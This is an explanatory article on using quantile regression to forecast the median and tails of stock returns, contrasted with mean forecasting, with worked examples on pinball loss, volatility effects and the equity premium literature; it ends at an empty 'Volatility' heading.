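# Quantile regression for forecasting the tails and median of stock returns, and how it differs from forecasting the mean

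## Means, medians and quantiles of returns, and the loss that targets each

Quantile regression estimates the level that an outcome will fall below with a chosen probability, given what the forecaster knows beforehand. Ordinary regression estimates an average instead. For next month's stock market return, ordinary regression might give an expected return of 0.6%, while quantile regression might give a 5% chance of a return below −7%, a 50% chance of a return below 0.8% and a 95% chance of a return below 8%. These forecasts are useful in finance because a fund manager or a bank often cares more about how bad a bad month could be than about the average month. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting methods, lists financial risk management among the fields where decisions depend on the tails of the forecast distribution and not on the expected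 outcome.

Mean regression and quantile regression both fit a straight line that links something known today, such as recent market volatility, to next month's return. They differ in the penalty for forecast errors that the fitting procedure minimises, and that penalty determines whether the line follows the mean, the median or a tail of the returns.

### Returns and their distribution

A stock's monthly return is the change in its price plus any dividend, divided by the price at the start of the month. A share that starts the month at $100, pays a $1 dividend and ends at $103 has returned 4%. Researchers usually forecast the excess return, which is the return minus the return on a safe asset over the same month. The safe asset is usually the Treasury bill, a short-term debt of the US government. If bills returned 0.3% that month, the share's excess return was 3.7%.

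The conditional distribution of next month's return is the range of possible returns together with their probabilities, given today's information. It changes with that information, so the range of likely returns is different in the month after a crash than in a quiet summer month. The function $F(y)$ is the probability, given today's information, that next month's return is at or below $y$.

The mean of this distribution is the average of possible returns, weighted by probability. The median is the level with half the probability on either side. For $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the $\tau$-quantile is the level $q$ that the return falls below with probability $\tau$, so $F(q) = \tau$. The median is therefore the 0.5-quantile, and the 0.05-quantile marks off the worst 5% of outcomes. If more than one $q$ satisfies $F(q) = \tau$, the convention is to pick the smallest.

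The mean and median are equal in a symmetric distribution but can have opposite signs in a skewed one, as they do for monthly excess returns on individual US stocks. *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (Bessembinder, 2018) pools about 3.6 million monthly returns on US common stocks from July 1926 to December 2016. The average return was 1.13% a month, against 0.37% for Treasury bills, so the mean excess return was about 0.76%. But only 47.8% of the monthly returns exceeded the Treasury bill return for the same month, so the median excess return was below zero. A minority of very large gains accounts for the difference. The pool mixes all stocks and dates, so it is not the conditional distribution of any one stock. Still, Bessembinder found the same skew towards large gains in 1,005 of the 1,086 calendar months when he examined each separately.

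The lognormal distribution, a standard simple model of returns, shows how much volatility it takes to drive the two apart. Let $R$ be the excess return and suppose that $\ln(1+R)$ follows a normal bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$\text{mean}(R) = e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2} - 1, \qquad \text{median}(R) = e^{\mu} - 1.$$

The median is always lower than the mean, by roughly half the variance. Bessembinder calculates that a stock with a mean excess return of 0.8% a month has a negative median once $\sigma$ passes 12.62%. The standard deviation of individual monthly returns in the data is 18.1%, and at a $\sigma$ of 18% the formula gives a median of about −0.8%. For the whole market, with companies weighted by size, the monthly standard deviation is 5.4%, which implies a gap of only about 0.15 percentage points. So the choice between mean and median matters a great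 deal for a single stock and much less for the index, at least over one month.

Longer horizons widen the gap between the mean and the median because returns compound. Bessembinder gives the example of a stock that gains or loses 20% with equal chances in each of two periods. The possible two-period returns are 44% (probability one quarter), −4% (one half) and −36% (one quarter). The mean is zero, the median is −4%, and the chance of a loss is 75%. Bessembinder's update, *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (2026), reports a mean lifetime return of more than 30,000% and a median of −6.9% across 29,754 stocks.

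### A regression for the mean, and one for each quantile

The standard way to forecast the mean is the predictive regression

$$r_{t+1} = a + b\,x_t + e_{t+1}.$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the excess return in month $t+1$, and $x_t$ is a predictor that is public by the end of month $t$, such as the dividend-price ratio (a year's dividends divided by the current price). The last term is the part of the return that the predictor doesn't explain. It averages zero whatever the value of $x_t$, so the forecast $a + b\,x_t$ is the conditional mean. With made-up coefficients $a = -0.4$ and $b = 0.3$, a dividend-price ratio of 3% gives a forecast of 0.5%, and a ratio of 4% gives 0.8%.

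Forecasts of the mean explain very little of the variation in returns. The variance of returns is the sum of the variance of the conditional mean, which a perfect forecaster of the mean could capture, and the variance around it, which no forecast of the mean can explain. The first part's share of the total is the upper limit on $R^2$, the usual measure of fit. Noguer i Alonso and Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, note that studies of daily stock returns typically report an $R^2$ below 1% on new data. At an $R^2$ of 1%, the standard deviation of the forecasts is one tenth that of the returns.

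The linear quantile model keeps the equation and lets the coefficients depend on $\tau$:

$$Q_\tau(r_{t+1} \mid x_t) = a(\tau) + b(\tau)\,x_t.$$

The left side is the conditional $\tau$-quantile of next month's return. Each quantile level has its own intercept and slope, and the quantile slope $b(\tau)$ is the change in the $\tau$-quantile when the predictor rises by one unit. *Inference in Predictive Quantile Regressions* (Maynard, Shimotsu and Kuriyama, 2024) uses this form to test whether valuation ratios such as dividend-price forecast the median and tails of stock returns.

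An invented example shows what the extra freedom allows. Let $x_t$ be last month's realized volatility in percent, computed from that month's daily returns.

| Quantile level | Intercept | Slope | Forecast at volatility 4 | Forecast at volatility 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −7.0% | −13.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.95 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 8.0% | 14.0% |

Volatility has no effect on the median here but a large effect on both tails. The two tails move by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the mean would hardly move either, and an analyst who ran only the mean regression would probably discard volatility as a predictor.

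In *Fixed-smoothing Uniform Inference for Quantile Regression*, Chen, Galvao and colleagues (2026) fitted the linear quantile model to monthly excess returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The predictor was the previous month's stock variance, which is realized volatility squared. After a volatile month, the lower quantiles of the next month's return were lower and the upper quantiles higher, while the median hardly moved. If a predictor instead had the same slope at every quantile level, a change in it would move the whole distribution up or down without altering its shape, which statisticians call a location shift. The mean slope would then equal the common quantile slope, so the mean alone would show the predictor's full effect.

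Linear quantile regression assumes that each conditional quantile is a straight line, but the true quantiles may well curve. In their textbook chapter *Quantile Regression*, Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke point out that the method is still useful when they do, just as ordinary regression is still useful when the true conditional mean is not a straight line.

### A loss for each target

A loss function assigns a penalty to a forecast, given the outcome that followed. Fitting a regression means choosing the coefficients with the smallest total penalty on past data, so the loss function determines what the fitted line estimates.

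Squared error penalizes a forecast $q$ of a return $r$ by $(r-q)^2$. When $q$ rises slightly, the average penalty changes in proportion to $-2$ times the average of $r-q$. This change is zero only when $q$ is the mean, so the mean is the best forecast under squared error. Under absolute error, $|r-q|$, raising $q$ by one unit reduces the penalty by one unit for each outcome that remains above $q$ and increases it by one unit for each outcome already below. The best $q$ has equal probability above and below it, so it is the median.

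Pinball loss generalises absolute error by charging different rates on the two sides:

$$\rho_\tau(u) = u\,\bigl(\tau - I(u<0)\bigr), \qquad u = r - q,$$

where $I(u<0)$ equals 1 if the return fell below the forecast and 0 otherwise. A return that lands $d$ points above the forecast costs $\tau d$. A return that lands $d$ points below costs $(1-\tau)d$. With $\tau = 0.05$, one point below costs 0.95 and one point above costs 0.05, a ratio of 19 to 1. Plotted against the error, the loss is a V with one side steeper than the other. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, record its other names: check loss and tick loss, because the tilted V looks like a tick mark, and lin-lin loss, because it is linear on each side. At $\tau = 0.5$ the sides are equally steep and the loss is half the absolute error.

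The $\tau$-quantile minimises the average pinball loss. To prove this by balancing the weights on returns above and below the forecast, we start from a forecast $q$ and raise it by a tiny amount $d$.

1. With probability $1 - F(q)$ the return is above the forecast. The forecast has moved closer to it, so the penalty falls by $\tau d$.
2. With probability $F(q)$ the return is below the forecast. The forecast has moved further away, so the penalty rises by $(1-\tau)d$.
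3. The average change is $(1-\tau)F(q)\,d - \tau\,(1-F(q))\,d$, which simplifies to $(F(q) - \tau)\,d$.

Raising the forecast $q$ lowers the average penalty while $F(q)$ is below $\tau$ and increases it once $F(q)$ is above $\tau$. The minimum is therefore where $F(q) = \tau$, which is the definition of the $\tau$-quantile. For $\tau = 0.05$, the 95% of outcomes above the forecast, at a weight of 0.05 each, exactly offset the 5% below it, at a weight of 0.95 each. The calculation depends only on the probability on each side of the forecast, not on how far away the outcomes lie, which will matter for outliers.

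The mean, the median and each quantile are "elicitable", which means that each has a loss for which a forecaster who knew the true distribution would get the lowest average by reporting exactly that number. Anyone can therefore compare two forecasters by averaging their losses over past outcomes, without knowing the true distribution. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the general theory. Pinball loss belongs to a family of losses that target a quantile. The others come from applying the same increasing function to both the forecast and the return inside the pinball formula, and under mild conditions no loss outside this family works. Some targets are not elicitable. These generally include the sum of two different quantiles, as well as expected shortfall (the average investment loss in the worst cases) on its own.

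Gneiting shows with a simulation how a mismatch between target and loss can rank the wrong forecaster first. The simulation generates a highly volatile daily asset value by squaring a random draw whose variance changes from day to day. A "statistician" knows the process and forecasts the true conditional mean, while an "optimist" always forecasts 5 and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the statistician has the lowest average squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has the lowest average absolute error, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, despite ignoring all information. The distribution is so skewed towards large values that its median is only 0.455 times its mean, so the true mean is a poor forecast of the median. A forecaster who knows the process and forecasts the conditional median has an average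 absolute error of 0.86.

Noguer i Alonso and Franklin compared several pretrained neural networks for time series on the daily returns of five large US companies. They deliberately scored the models on absolute error, although most had been trained on squared error or something close to it. The baseline was a forecast of zero every day. Zero is the best forecast under squared error if daily returns have no predictable mean, and it is also close to the median return for these stocks, which makes it a good naive forecast under absolute error too. The models' improvements on this baseline were tiny, and only two passed a one-sided significance test, one model's on Amazon and another's on Google.

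### Ten returns worked through

Suppose the return next month is equally likely to be any of these ten values, in percent:

−12, −6, −3, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8

The ten returns add up to −3, so the mean is −0.3. Five of them are at or below 0 and five are at or above 1, so any number from 0 to 1 is a median, and 0.5 is the usual choice. For the 10% quantile, $\tau = 0.1$. A forecast of −12 has no return below it. The other nine returns lie above it by a total of 117 points, so the total loss is 0.1 × 117 = 11.7, an average of 1.17 over the ten returns. A forecast of −6 has one return below it, by 6 points, which adds a loss of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The returns above it are a total of 63 points away, which adds 0.1 × 63 = 6.3. The total loss is again 11.7 and the average 1.17.

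Every forecast between −12 and −6 gives the same average loss. Raising the forecast by one point within that gap adds 0.9 to the loss on the one return below it and subtracts 0.1 from the loss on each of the nine returns above it, so the total stays the same. Outside the gap the average loss is higher, reaching 1.47 at both −15 and −3.

Used as a 10% quantile forecast, the mean of −0.3 has an average pinball loss of 2.08, which is 78% higher than the best attainable. The four returns below the mean lie a total of 20.8 points under it, and the six above lie a total of 20.8 points over it, because deviations from a mean always sum to zero. Pinball loss weights the points under the forecast by 0.9 and the points over it by 0.1, so the total loss is 0.9 × 20.8 + 0.1 × 20.8 = 20.8, or 2.08 per return. The table shows the three losses for a 10% quantile (−9, the middle of the gap), the mean and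 the median.

| Forecast | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Average pinball loss, $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | 104.90 | 9.30 | **1.17** |
| −0.3 | **29.21** | 4.16 | 2.08 |
| 0.5 | 29.85 | **4.10** | 2.37 |

Each column has its minimum in a different row. The mean and the median are close together here, so squared error and absolute error each give them nearly the same score. The tail forecast scores far worse under both.

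If the worst return changes from −12 to −30 and the others stay the same, the sum falls to −21 and the mean falls by 1.8 points, from −0.3 to −2.1. The median does not change, because five returns are still at or below 0 and five are at or above 1. The range of best 10% forecasts widens, because its lower end is the worst return. Its upper end stays at −6, because exactly one return is still below −6 and the weights balance as before. Any forecast from −30 to −6 is now equally good, with an average loss of 2.79. By the convention that picks the smallest value, the 10% quantile falls by the full 18 points, ten times as much as the mean.

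This qualifies the common claim that quantiles are immune to outliers. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, states the property more exactly: quantiles are local, so probability can move around on either side of one without changing it, provided that none crosses from one side to the other. The 20% quantile of the ten returns, anywhere from −6 to −3, does not change when −12 becomes −30. But an estimate that depends on the single worst return can change when that return does. With 1,000 returns, about 50 lie below the 5% quantile, so the size of the worst one does not affect it. The 0.1% quantile is as exposed to the worst return as the 10% quantile was with ten returns.

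The ten returns had no predictor. Putting one in takes a single substitution, which is the contribution of Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*. Where the single forecast $q$ stood, write $a + b\,x_t$, and choose $a$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_{t} \rho_\tau\bigl(r_{t+1} - a - b\,x_t\bigr).$$

Roger Boscovich fitted lines by minimising absolute error in the 18th century, and Francis Edgeworth proposed a full median regression in 1888. The idea received little attention until the 1950s, when economists recognised that linear programming could solve the problem. As far as Koenker knows, nobody before the mid-1970s thought it worth fitting lines for quantiles other than the median.

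The counting argument also holds for a fitted line. If the model has $p$ coefficients, including an intercept, and $N$ of the $n$ returns fall strictly below the line, then barring coincidences in the data $\tau$ lies between $N/n$ and $(N+p)/n$. For 600 months of data, an intercept, one predictor and $\tau = 0.05$, that means 28, 29 or 30 months fall below the line. Least squares balances distances instead of counts, so the errors above its line and the errors below it have the same total size, as in the earlier example with 20.8 points.

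### What fat tails change

Stock returns have fat tails, with extreme values occurring far more often than a normal distribution would predict. Meligkotsidou et al. (2014), who also forecast market returns with quantile regression, call the evidence against normally distributed returns "overwhelming". Under squared error, an error of 20 points counts a hundred times as much as an error of 2 points. Under absolute loss it counts ten times as much, as it does under pinball loss when both errors are on the same side. A few hundred months of data may include only a handful of crash months, and these can therefore dominate a mean regression.

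The Huber loss, a popular remedy for outliers, is quadratic for small errors and linear beyond a threshold. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) recommends it as the default where an analyst suspects outliers. With a threshold of 10 points, the best Huber forecast for the ten returns is −0.11, and it stays at −0.11 when the −12 return becomes −30. But this forecast is neither the mean nor a median, and it depends on the threshold, so it doesn't tell an investor the expected profit. Pinball loss has a target with a plain meaning at every $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.05$, the target is the quantity that banks report, with the sign reversed, as Value-at-Risk.

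The median is less sensitive to outliers than the mean, but average profit depends on the mean. Someone who invests $100 at the start of each month and gets each of the ten returns once loses $3 in total, or $21 if the −12 is replaced by −30. The median is between 0 and 1 in both cases, so an investor who buys whenever the median forecast is positive would buy both times. Discarding the outliers makes the estimate steadier, but it leaves out some of the investor's gains and losses.

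For individual stocks the error goes the other way, because their median excess return is negative and their mean is positive. A fund that holds many of them earns roughly the mean, so a forecaster who switched to the median for robustness would wrongly advise that fund not to invest. The median better indicates the likely outcome for someone who holds a single stock. Bessembinder simulated a strategy that held one randomly chosen stock each month from 1926 to 2016, and it underperformed Treasury bills in 73% of the runs.

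The median can stand in for the mean when the conditional distribution is symmetric, because the two are then equal. The choice between median and mean regression then depends only on which estimates that value more precisely. Bassett and Koenker suggested estimators built from regression quantiles that are about as precise as least squares when errors are normal and much more precise for many non-normal distributions. Monthly market index returns are close enough to symmetric that this is a real argument for median-type methods even when the goal is to forecast the mean. The argument is weak for single stocks, whose monthly returns have a skewness coefficient of 6.96 in Bessembinder's pooled sample, compared with zero for a symmetric distribution.

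## Why the tails can be predictable when the mean is not

Most of the variables that economists have proposed over the decades to forecast the market's mean return have failed on new data. Volatility is much easier to forecast, and it can move both tails while the mean hardly changes, as in the previous section's invented example.

### The record of mean forecasts

Researchers usually judge a forecast of the market's mean excess return (the "equity premium") against the average of all past excess returns, a benchmark that ignores every predictor. Each month they refit the regression on the data up to that point, forecast the next return and record the error. The out-of-sample $R^2$ compares the two sets of errors:

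$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t - \hat r_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t - \bar r_t)^2}.$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the regression forecast and $\bar r_t$ is the average return before month $t$. A negative value means that the past average had smaller squared errors than the regression.

Goyal and Welch, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (circulated in 2004, published in 2008), tested dividend-price ratios, earnings-price ratios, interest rates and other popular predictors, and found that none would have helped an investor beat the past average. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, quote their conclusion that the profession had "yet to find some variable that has meaningful and robust" power to forecast the equity premium.

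The later record is only slightly better. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) retested the 17 original variables and 29 newer ones on data through 2021. More than a third of the newer variables were no longer significant even in-sample, meaning on the data used to fit the regression. Half of the rest did poorly out of sample, and a small number still worked reasonably well. An earlier draft with data through 2020, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II* (Welch, Goyal and Zafirov), lists 54 regressions, 38 of which have a negative out-of-sample $R^2$. A predictor that Kelly and Pruitt proposed in 2013 has an in-sample t-statistic of 3.44, far above the usual threshold for significance, but an out-of-sample $R^2$ of −2.21%.

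Estimation error is part of why the mean is hard to forecast. A regression has to estimate a slope, which the past average does not, and with $n$ months of data the error in that slope adds roughly $1/n$ of the return variance to the average squared error. After 20 years of monthly data, that is about 0.42%. A predictor with a true $R^2$ of 0.4% would therefore at best match the past average, even though it does predict returns.

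Campbell and Thompson replied that no sensible investor would have used the regressions in their raw form. In the early 1930s earnings were very high relative to prices, which ought to signal high future returns, but the estimated slope was negative, so the regression predicted a negative premium. They set the slope to zero whenever it had the wrong sign, and the forecast to zero whenever it was negative. These restrictions almost always improved the results and never worsened them, but the gains were small. For example, the ratio of ten-year average earnings to price reached a monthly out-of-sample $R^2$ of 0.43%.

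A small $R^2$ can still be worth money. Let $S$ be the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean excess return divided by its standard deviation. Campbell and Thompson show that for an investor who trades off mean against variance, using the predictor increases the average portfolio return by the proportion

$$\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}\cdot\frac{1+S^2}{S^2} \approx \frac{R^2}{S^2}.$$

The monthly Sharpe ratio since 1871 is 0.108, so $S^2$ is about 1.2%, and 0.43/1.2 gives a 36% higher average return. With a risk-aversion coefficient of three, the gain is about 1.7% a year, though part of it is compensation for taking more risk. In *Do return prediction models add economic value?*, Cenesizoglu and Timmermann (2012) found that models very often had larger squared errors than a constant premium but still added value when used to choose a portfolio. Their models forecast volatility as well as the mean, so some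 of that value may have come from volatility.

More flexible models haven't clearly made the mean easier to predict. Kelly and colleagues reported in 2024 that regressions on thousands of artificial predictors time the market better the more predictors they have, which they called a "virtue of complexity". In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced this result to the past average return. Kelly and colleagues had left out the intercept and not centred the predictors on zero, so their forecasts were correlated with the past average. When Guo and colleagues centred the predictors, the forecasting power disappeared. They also proved that if the predictors have no true power, the best model of this kind shrinks every slope to zero, which leaves only the past average.

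Some recent studies report positive results. *Skewness Dispersion and Stock Market Returns* (2026) reports that its predictor beat the past average out of sample, with all but one of its test statistics significant at the 1% level. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) describes the return forecasts of pretrained time-series models as informative, even when the model version predates the forecast. These results are very new, though, and many of the predictors that Goyal and colleagues retested also looked good when they were new.

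### How a change in spread moves each quantile

Suppose that a predictor $x_t$ can affect both the centre and the spread of next month's return:

$$r_{t+1} = b_0 + b_1 x_t + (c_0 + c_1 x_t)\,e_{t+1}.$$

The shock $e_{t+1}$ has mean zero, is independent of $x_t$ and has the same distribution every month. The factor $c_0 + c_1 x_t$ is positive and stretches or shrinks the shock. To find the $\tau$-quantile of the return:

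1. The return is at or below $q$ exactly when $e_{t+1}$ is at or below $(q - b_0 - b_1 x_t)/(c_0 + c_1 x_t)$.
2. This has probability $\tau$ when that expression equals $Q_e(\tau)$, the $\tau$-quantile of the shock.
3. Solving for $q$ gives

$$Q_\tau(r_{t+1}\mid x_t) = b_0 + c_0 Q_e(\tau) + \bigl[b_1 + c_1 Q_e(\tau)\bigr]\,x_t.$$

The quantile slope is therefore $b_1 + c_1 Q_e(\tau)$, a formula that Maynard and colleagues also give. The slope of the mean is $b_1$, because the shock averages zero.

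Now let $b_1 = 0$, so that the predictor affects only the spread, and let the shock be symmetric. The slope of the mean is zero, and so is the slope of the median, because a symmetric shock with mean zero also has a median of zero. The slopes at matching quantiles in the two tails are equal and opposite. For a normal shock with standard deviation 1, they are $-1.645\,c_1$ at the 5% quantile and $+1.645\,c_1$ at the 95% quantile. The slope shrinks toward zero nearer the median, and at the 25% quantile it is $-0.674\,c_1$, about two fifths as steep as at 5%.

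In any linear quantile model, the slope of the mean is the average of the quantile slopes over all levels from 0 to 1. Opposite slopes in the two tails can therefore cancel in a mean regression.

### A calm month and a volatile month

Suppose a market's expected excess return is always 0.6% a month and its returns are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3% in calm months and 8% in volatile ones. Each quantile is the mean plus the standard deviation times a fixed number, −1.645 for the 5% quantile and +1.645 for the 95% quantile.

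| | Calm month | Volatile month |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and median | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 5% quantile | −4.3% | −12.6% |
| 95% quantile | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Chance of a positive return | 58% | 53% |

Suppose that half of all months are calm and half are volatile, and that a forecaster ignores the difference and always forecasts the overall 5% quantile, about −9.7%. Returns fall below that level in one volatile month in ten, but in only about one calm month in 3,000. The overall breach rate is the intended 5%, but the rate is too high in volatile months and too low in calm ones.

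Knowing which kind of month is coming reduces a forecaster's average pinball loss at the 5% quantile by 19%, from 0.70 with the constant forecast to 0.57. At the 25% quantile, it reduces the loss by about 5%. It doesn't reduce the loss at the median or the squared error of the mean forecast.

In the last row of the table, the chance of a gain changes although the mean does not. If returns are normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, that chance is $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Here $m/\sigma$ falls from 0.2 to 0.075 because $\sigma$ rises. Christoffersen and Diebold (2006), in *Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics*, showed more generally that predictable volatility makes the sign of the return predictable, so long as the expected return is not zero. If $m$ were zero here, the chance would be 50%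 in both kinds of month.

This sign predictability is hard to trade on. A gain is more likely than a loss in both kinds of month, so an investor who bets on the more likely direction would buy every month. The effect is larger over longer horizons. If each state lasted a whole year and the months were independent, the chance of a positive year would be about 76% in the calm state and 60% in the volatile one.

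### Why trading removes one kind of predictability

Suppose 0.6% is a normal monthly return for the risk of a $100 share, and everyone learns that the share will be worth $103 on average at the end of the month. Buyers will push the price up to $102.39, where the expected return over the coming month is back at 0.6%. Most of the forecast gain then arrives immediately, so even a correct forecast no longer offers buyers an unusually high expected return.

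If everyone learns instead that the month will be volatile but the average return will be the same, nobody can tell from this whether to buy or sell the share. Traders can buy options, which become more valuable when prices swing widely, but that raises the price of options without making the share less volatile. So a volatility forecast can remain accurate after it becomes public.

Campbell and Thompson's formula implies that a predictor with a monthly $R^2$ of 5% would make the investor's average return more than five times as high as it would be without the predictor. They write that regressions with a large $R^2$ "would be too profitable to believe". This argument tightly limits how well the mean can be forecast, but no similar limit applies to forecasts of volatility.

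The argument has a gap, however, because investors care about volatility. An investor who trades off mean against variance holds a share $m/(\gamma\sigma^2)$ of wealth in stocks, where $\gamma$ is the coefficient of risk aversion. With $\gamma = 3$ and a mean of 0.6%, that share is 222% in calm months (with borrowed money) and 31% in volatile ones. Investors cannot all sell at once, because someone must hold the shares. If they tried, the price would fall until the expected return was high enough for someone to hold them, so the mean would rise with volatility.

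If the average investor has $\gamma = 3$ and must hold 100% in stocks, the mean has to equal $3\sigma^2$, which is 0.27% in calm months and 1.92% in volatile ones. From a calm month to a volatile one, the 5% quantile then falls from −4.7% to −11.2%, the median rises by 1.65 points, and the 95% quantile rises from 5.2% to 15.1%. The chance of a gain now rises from 54% to 59%. Trading might not eliminate this predictability in the mean, because the higher expected return is a reward for risk.

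The data show little sign of such a strong link. With equal numbers of each kind of month, these figures imply an $R^2$ of about 1.8% for a regression of returns on the state. In the table by Welch and colleagues, past stock variance forecasts the mean with a t-statistic of −0.18, an in-sample $R^2$ of 0.02% and an out-of-sample $R^2$ of −0.32%. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the example assumes that investors know the state, while past variance is a noisy guide to the coming month. Martin's 2017 measure of risk from option prices does better in-sample, with the expected positive sign and a t-statistic of 1.69, but its out-of-sample $R^2$ is −2.90%.

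Evidence on the median is similar. *Changing Risk-Return Profiles* (Crump, Everaert and colleagues, 2018) regresses quarterly market returns on the previous quarter's volatility of financial-sector stocks and finds steep slopes in the tails but slopes of essentially zero for the mean and median. *Semiparametric Conditional Quantile Models for Financial Returns and Realized Volatility* (2013) reports that volatility measures have little power to forecast the median, and that for S&P 500 futures the relation is sometimes negative, whereas a reward for risk would make it positive. A risk premium that rises with volatility may well exist, but it is too small or too unstable to show up reliably, while volatility's effect on the tails is large.

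### A median that moves while the mean stands still

The shape of the distribution can also change while its mean and volatility stay the same. If the return is +1% with probability 0.9 and −9% with probability 0.1, the mean is 0.9% − 0.9% = 0 and the median is +1%. If the return is instead −1% with probability 0.9 and +9% with probability 0.1, the mean is still zero but the median is −1%. The standard deviation is 3% in both cases.

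Forecasts of the mean and of volatility would both miss the switch from one distribution to its mirror image, even though the chance of a gain drops from 90% to 10%, the 5% quantile rises from −9% to −1% and the 95% quantile rises from +1% to +9%. An investor worried about a large loss would much prefer the second distribution.

Skewness also matters when it is constant. If the shock $e$ in the model above has a long left tail, its median is above its mean of zero, so $Q_e(0.5)$ is positive. A rise in spread then raises the median of the return, with slope $c_1 Q_e(0.5)$, even though $b_1$ is zero.

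### The objection that it is only volatility

Even if the tails are predictable, quantile regression may not be needed to forecast them. If the return is a mean plus volatility times a shock whose distribution never changes, then every quantile is the mean plus volatility times a constant. A good volatility forecast and a fixed set of shock quantiles would then give the whole distribution. *Common Idiosyncratic Quantile Factors and Asset Prices* (2022) examines this case for a panel of stocks in which one factor drives means and another drives volatilities, and concludes that this structure describes the quantiles well.

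If the objection is right, quantile regression is redundant, and its estimates are also noisier than a volatility model's. A volatility model uses every return to estimate the spread, whereas a 5% quantile regression depends mainly on the few returns near that tail. A GARCH model, in which today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and squared return, is therefore the natural benchmark when testing quantile forecasts on new data.

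The objection also has implications for the slopes. The table shows how much each quantile changes when a predictor rises by one unit, for several kinds of effect. The skewed shock in the third row is 1 minus an exponential variable with mean 1, so its $\tau$-quantile is $1 + \ln\tau$. The last row shows the switch between the two distributions with a 3% standard deviation.

| What the predictor changes | 5% | 50% | 95% | Mean |
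|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location only | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Spread, symmetric shock | −1.64 | 0 | +1.64 | 0 |
| Spread, left-skewed shock | −2.00 | +0.31 | +0.95 | 0 |
| Spread and location together | −1.14 | +0.50 | +2.14 | +0.50 |
| Shape only | +8 | −2 | +8 | 0 |

Researchers often cite unequal tail slopes or a moving median as evidence that something besides volatility is changing. This inference is valid if shocks are symmetric, because changes in volatility with a constant mean then produce neither pattern. If shocks have a fixed skew, changes in volatility alone can produce both, as in the third row. In the fourth row, both occur because the mean moves with the spread.

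A stricter test uses the pattern of slopes across quantiles. If the shock keeps its shape, the slope $b_1 + c_1 Q_e(\tau)$ must rise steadily from the lowest quantile to the highest, fall steadily or stay constant, because $Q_e(\tau)$ rises with $\tau$. Slopes of +8, −2 and +8 break this rule, so no combination of a moving mean and a moving spread can explain them. Chen and colleagues provide a formal test of whether slopes rise steadily across quantiles.

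The intercepts give a further check. The intercept $b_0 + c_0 Q_e(\tau)$ and the slope $b_1 + c_1 Q_e(\tau)$ are both linear in $Q_e(\tau)$, so the points must lie on a straight line when slopes are plotted against intercepts. The invented volatility example in the previous section had intercepts of −1.0, 0.8 and 2.0 and slopes of −1.5, 0 and 1.5. The slope rises by 0.83 for each point of intercept between the 5% quantile and the median, and by 1.25 between the median and the 95% quantile. The points are not on a line, so the shape of that distribution changes a little as volatility rises. With real data, estimation noise would hide a departure this small.

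Some published results are hard to reconcile with a fixed shape. In *The Impact of Tail Risk on Stock Market Returns*, Chevapatrakul, Xu and Yao (2018) found that a measure of extreme-event risk strongly predicts the lower quantiles of market returns at horizons of up to a year, but found no association with the upper quantiles. Under a fixed shape, a predictor with a non-zero slope at the lower quantiles could have a zero slope at no more than one upper quantile. However, failing to detect an upper-tail effect doesn't prove that the effect is zero.

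One-sided effects like this suggest another reason why mean regressions find so little. If a predictor has a slope of −1 at every quantile level up to 0.2 and zero everywhere else, the slope of the mean is the average across all levels, −0.2. The effect in a mean regression is therefore one fifth as large as in the lower tail, and noise from the entire distribution makes it harder to detect. Chevapatrakul and colleagues extend the work of Kelly and Jiang, whose tail-risk measure forecasts the mean with a t-statistic of only 0.21 in the table by Welch and colleagues.

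Work on extreme price moves also provides evidence that the shape itself varies. According to *Predictive Quantile Regressions with Persistent and Heteroskedastic Predictors* (Demetrescu, Rodrigues and Taylor, 2023), Bollerslev and Todorov found in 2014 that the rate at which each tail thins out varies predictably over time, and that the tail of sudden large falls is much bigger than that of sudden large rises. A model with a single fixed shock distribution can have a permanently heavier left tail, but not tails whose thickness changes.

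Daily data from Hong Kong give the sceptic more support. *Quantile Regression for Location-Scale Time Series Models with Conditional Heteroscedasticity* (2014) fits a GARCH-type model to 5,216 daily returns on the Hang Seng index from 1993 to 2012, once for the whole distribution and then separately at every 2.5% quantile level. If the shape of the shocks never changes, the separate fits should agree with the single one apart from noise. They mostly do, but at the lower quantile levels the estimates differ notably for both the effect of yesterday's return and the persistence of volatility.

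## Choosing predictors: what has moved the tails and the median of market returns

Recent volatility has the best record of predicting both tails of market returns, mostly at horizons of a month to a quarter, followed by credit spreads. Valuation ratios seem to matter more for the risk of a large loss over one or two years. No predictor has forecast the median reliably on new data. Studies do not all agree on these findings, partly because they used different predictors, horizons and tests.

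### Volatility

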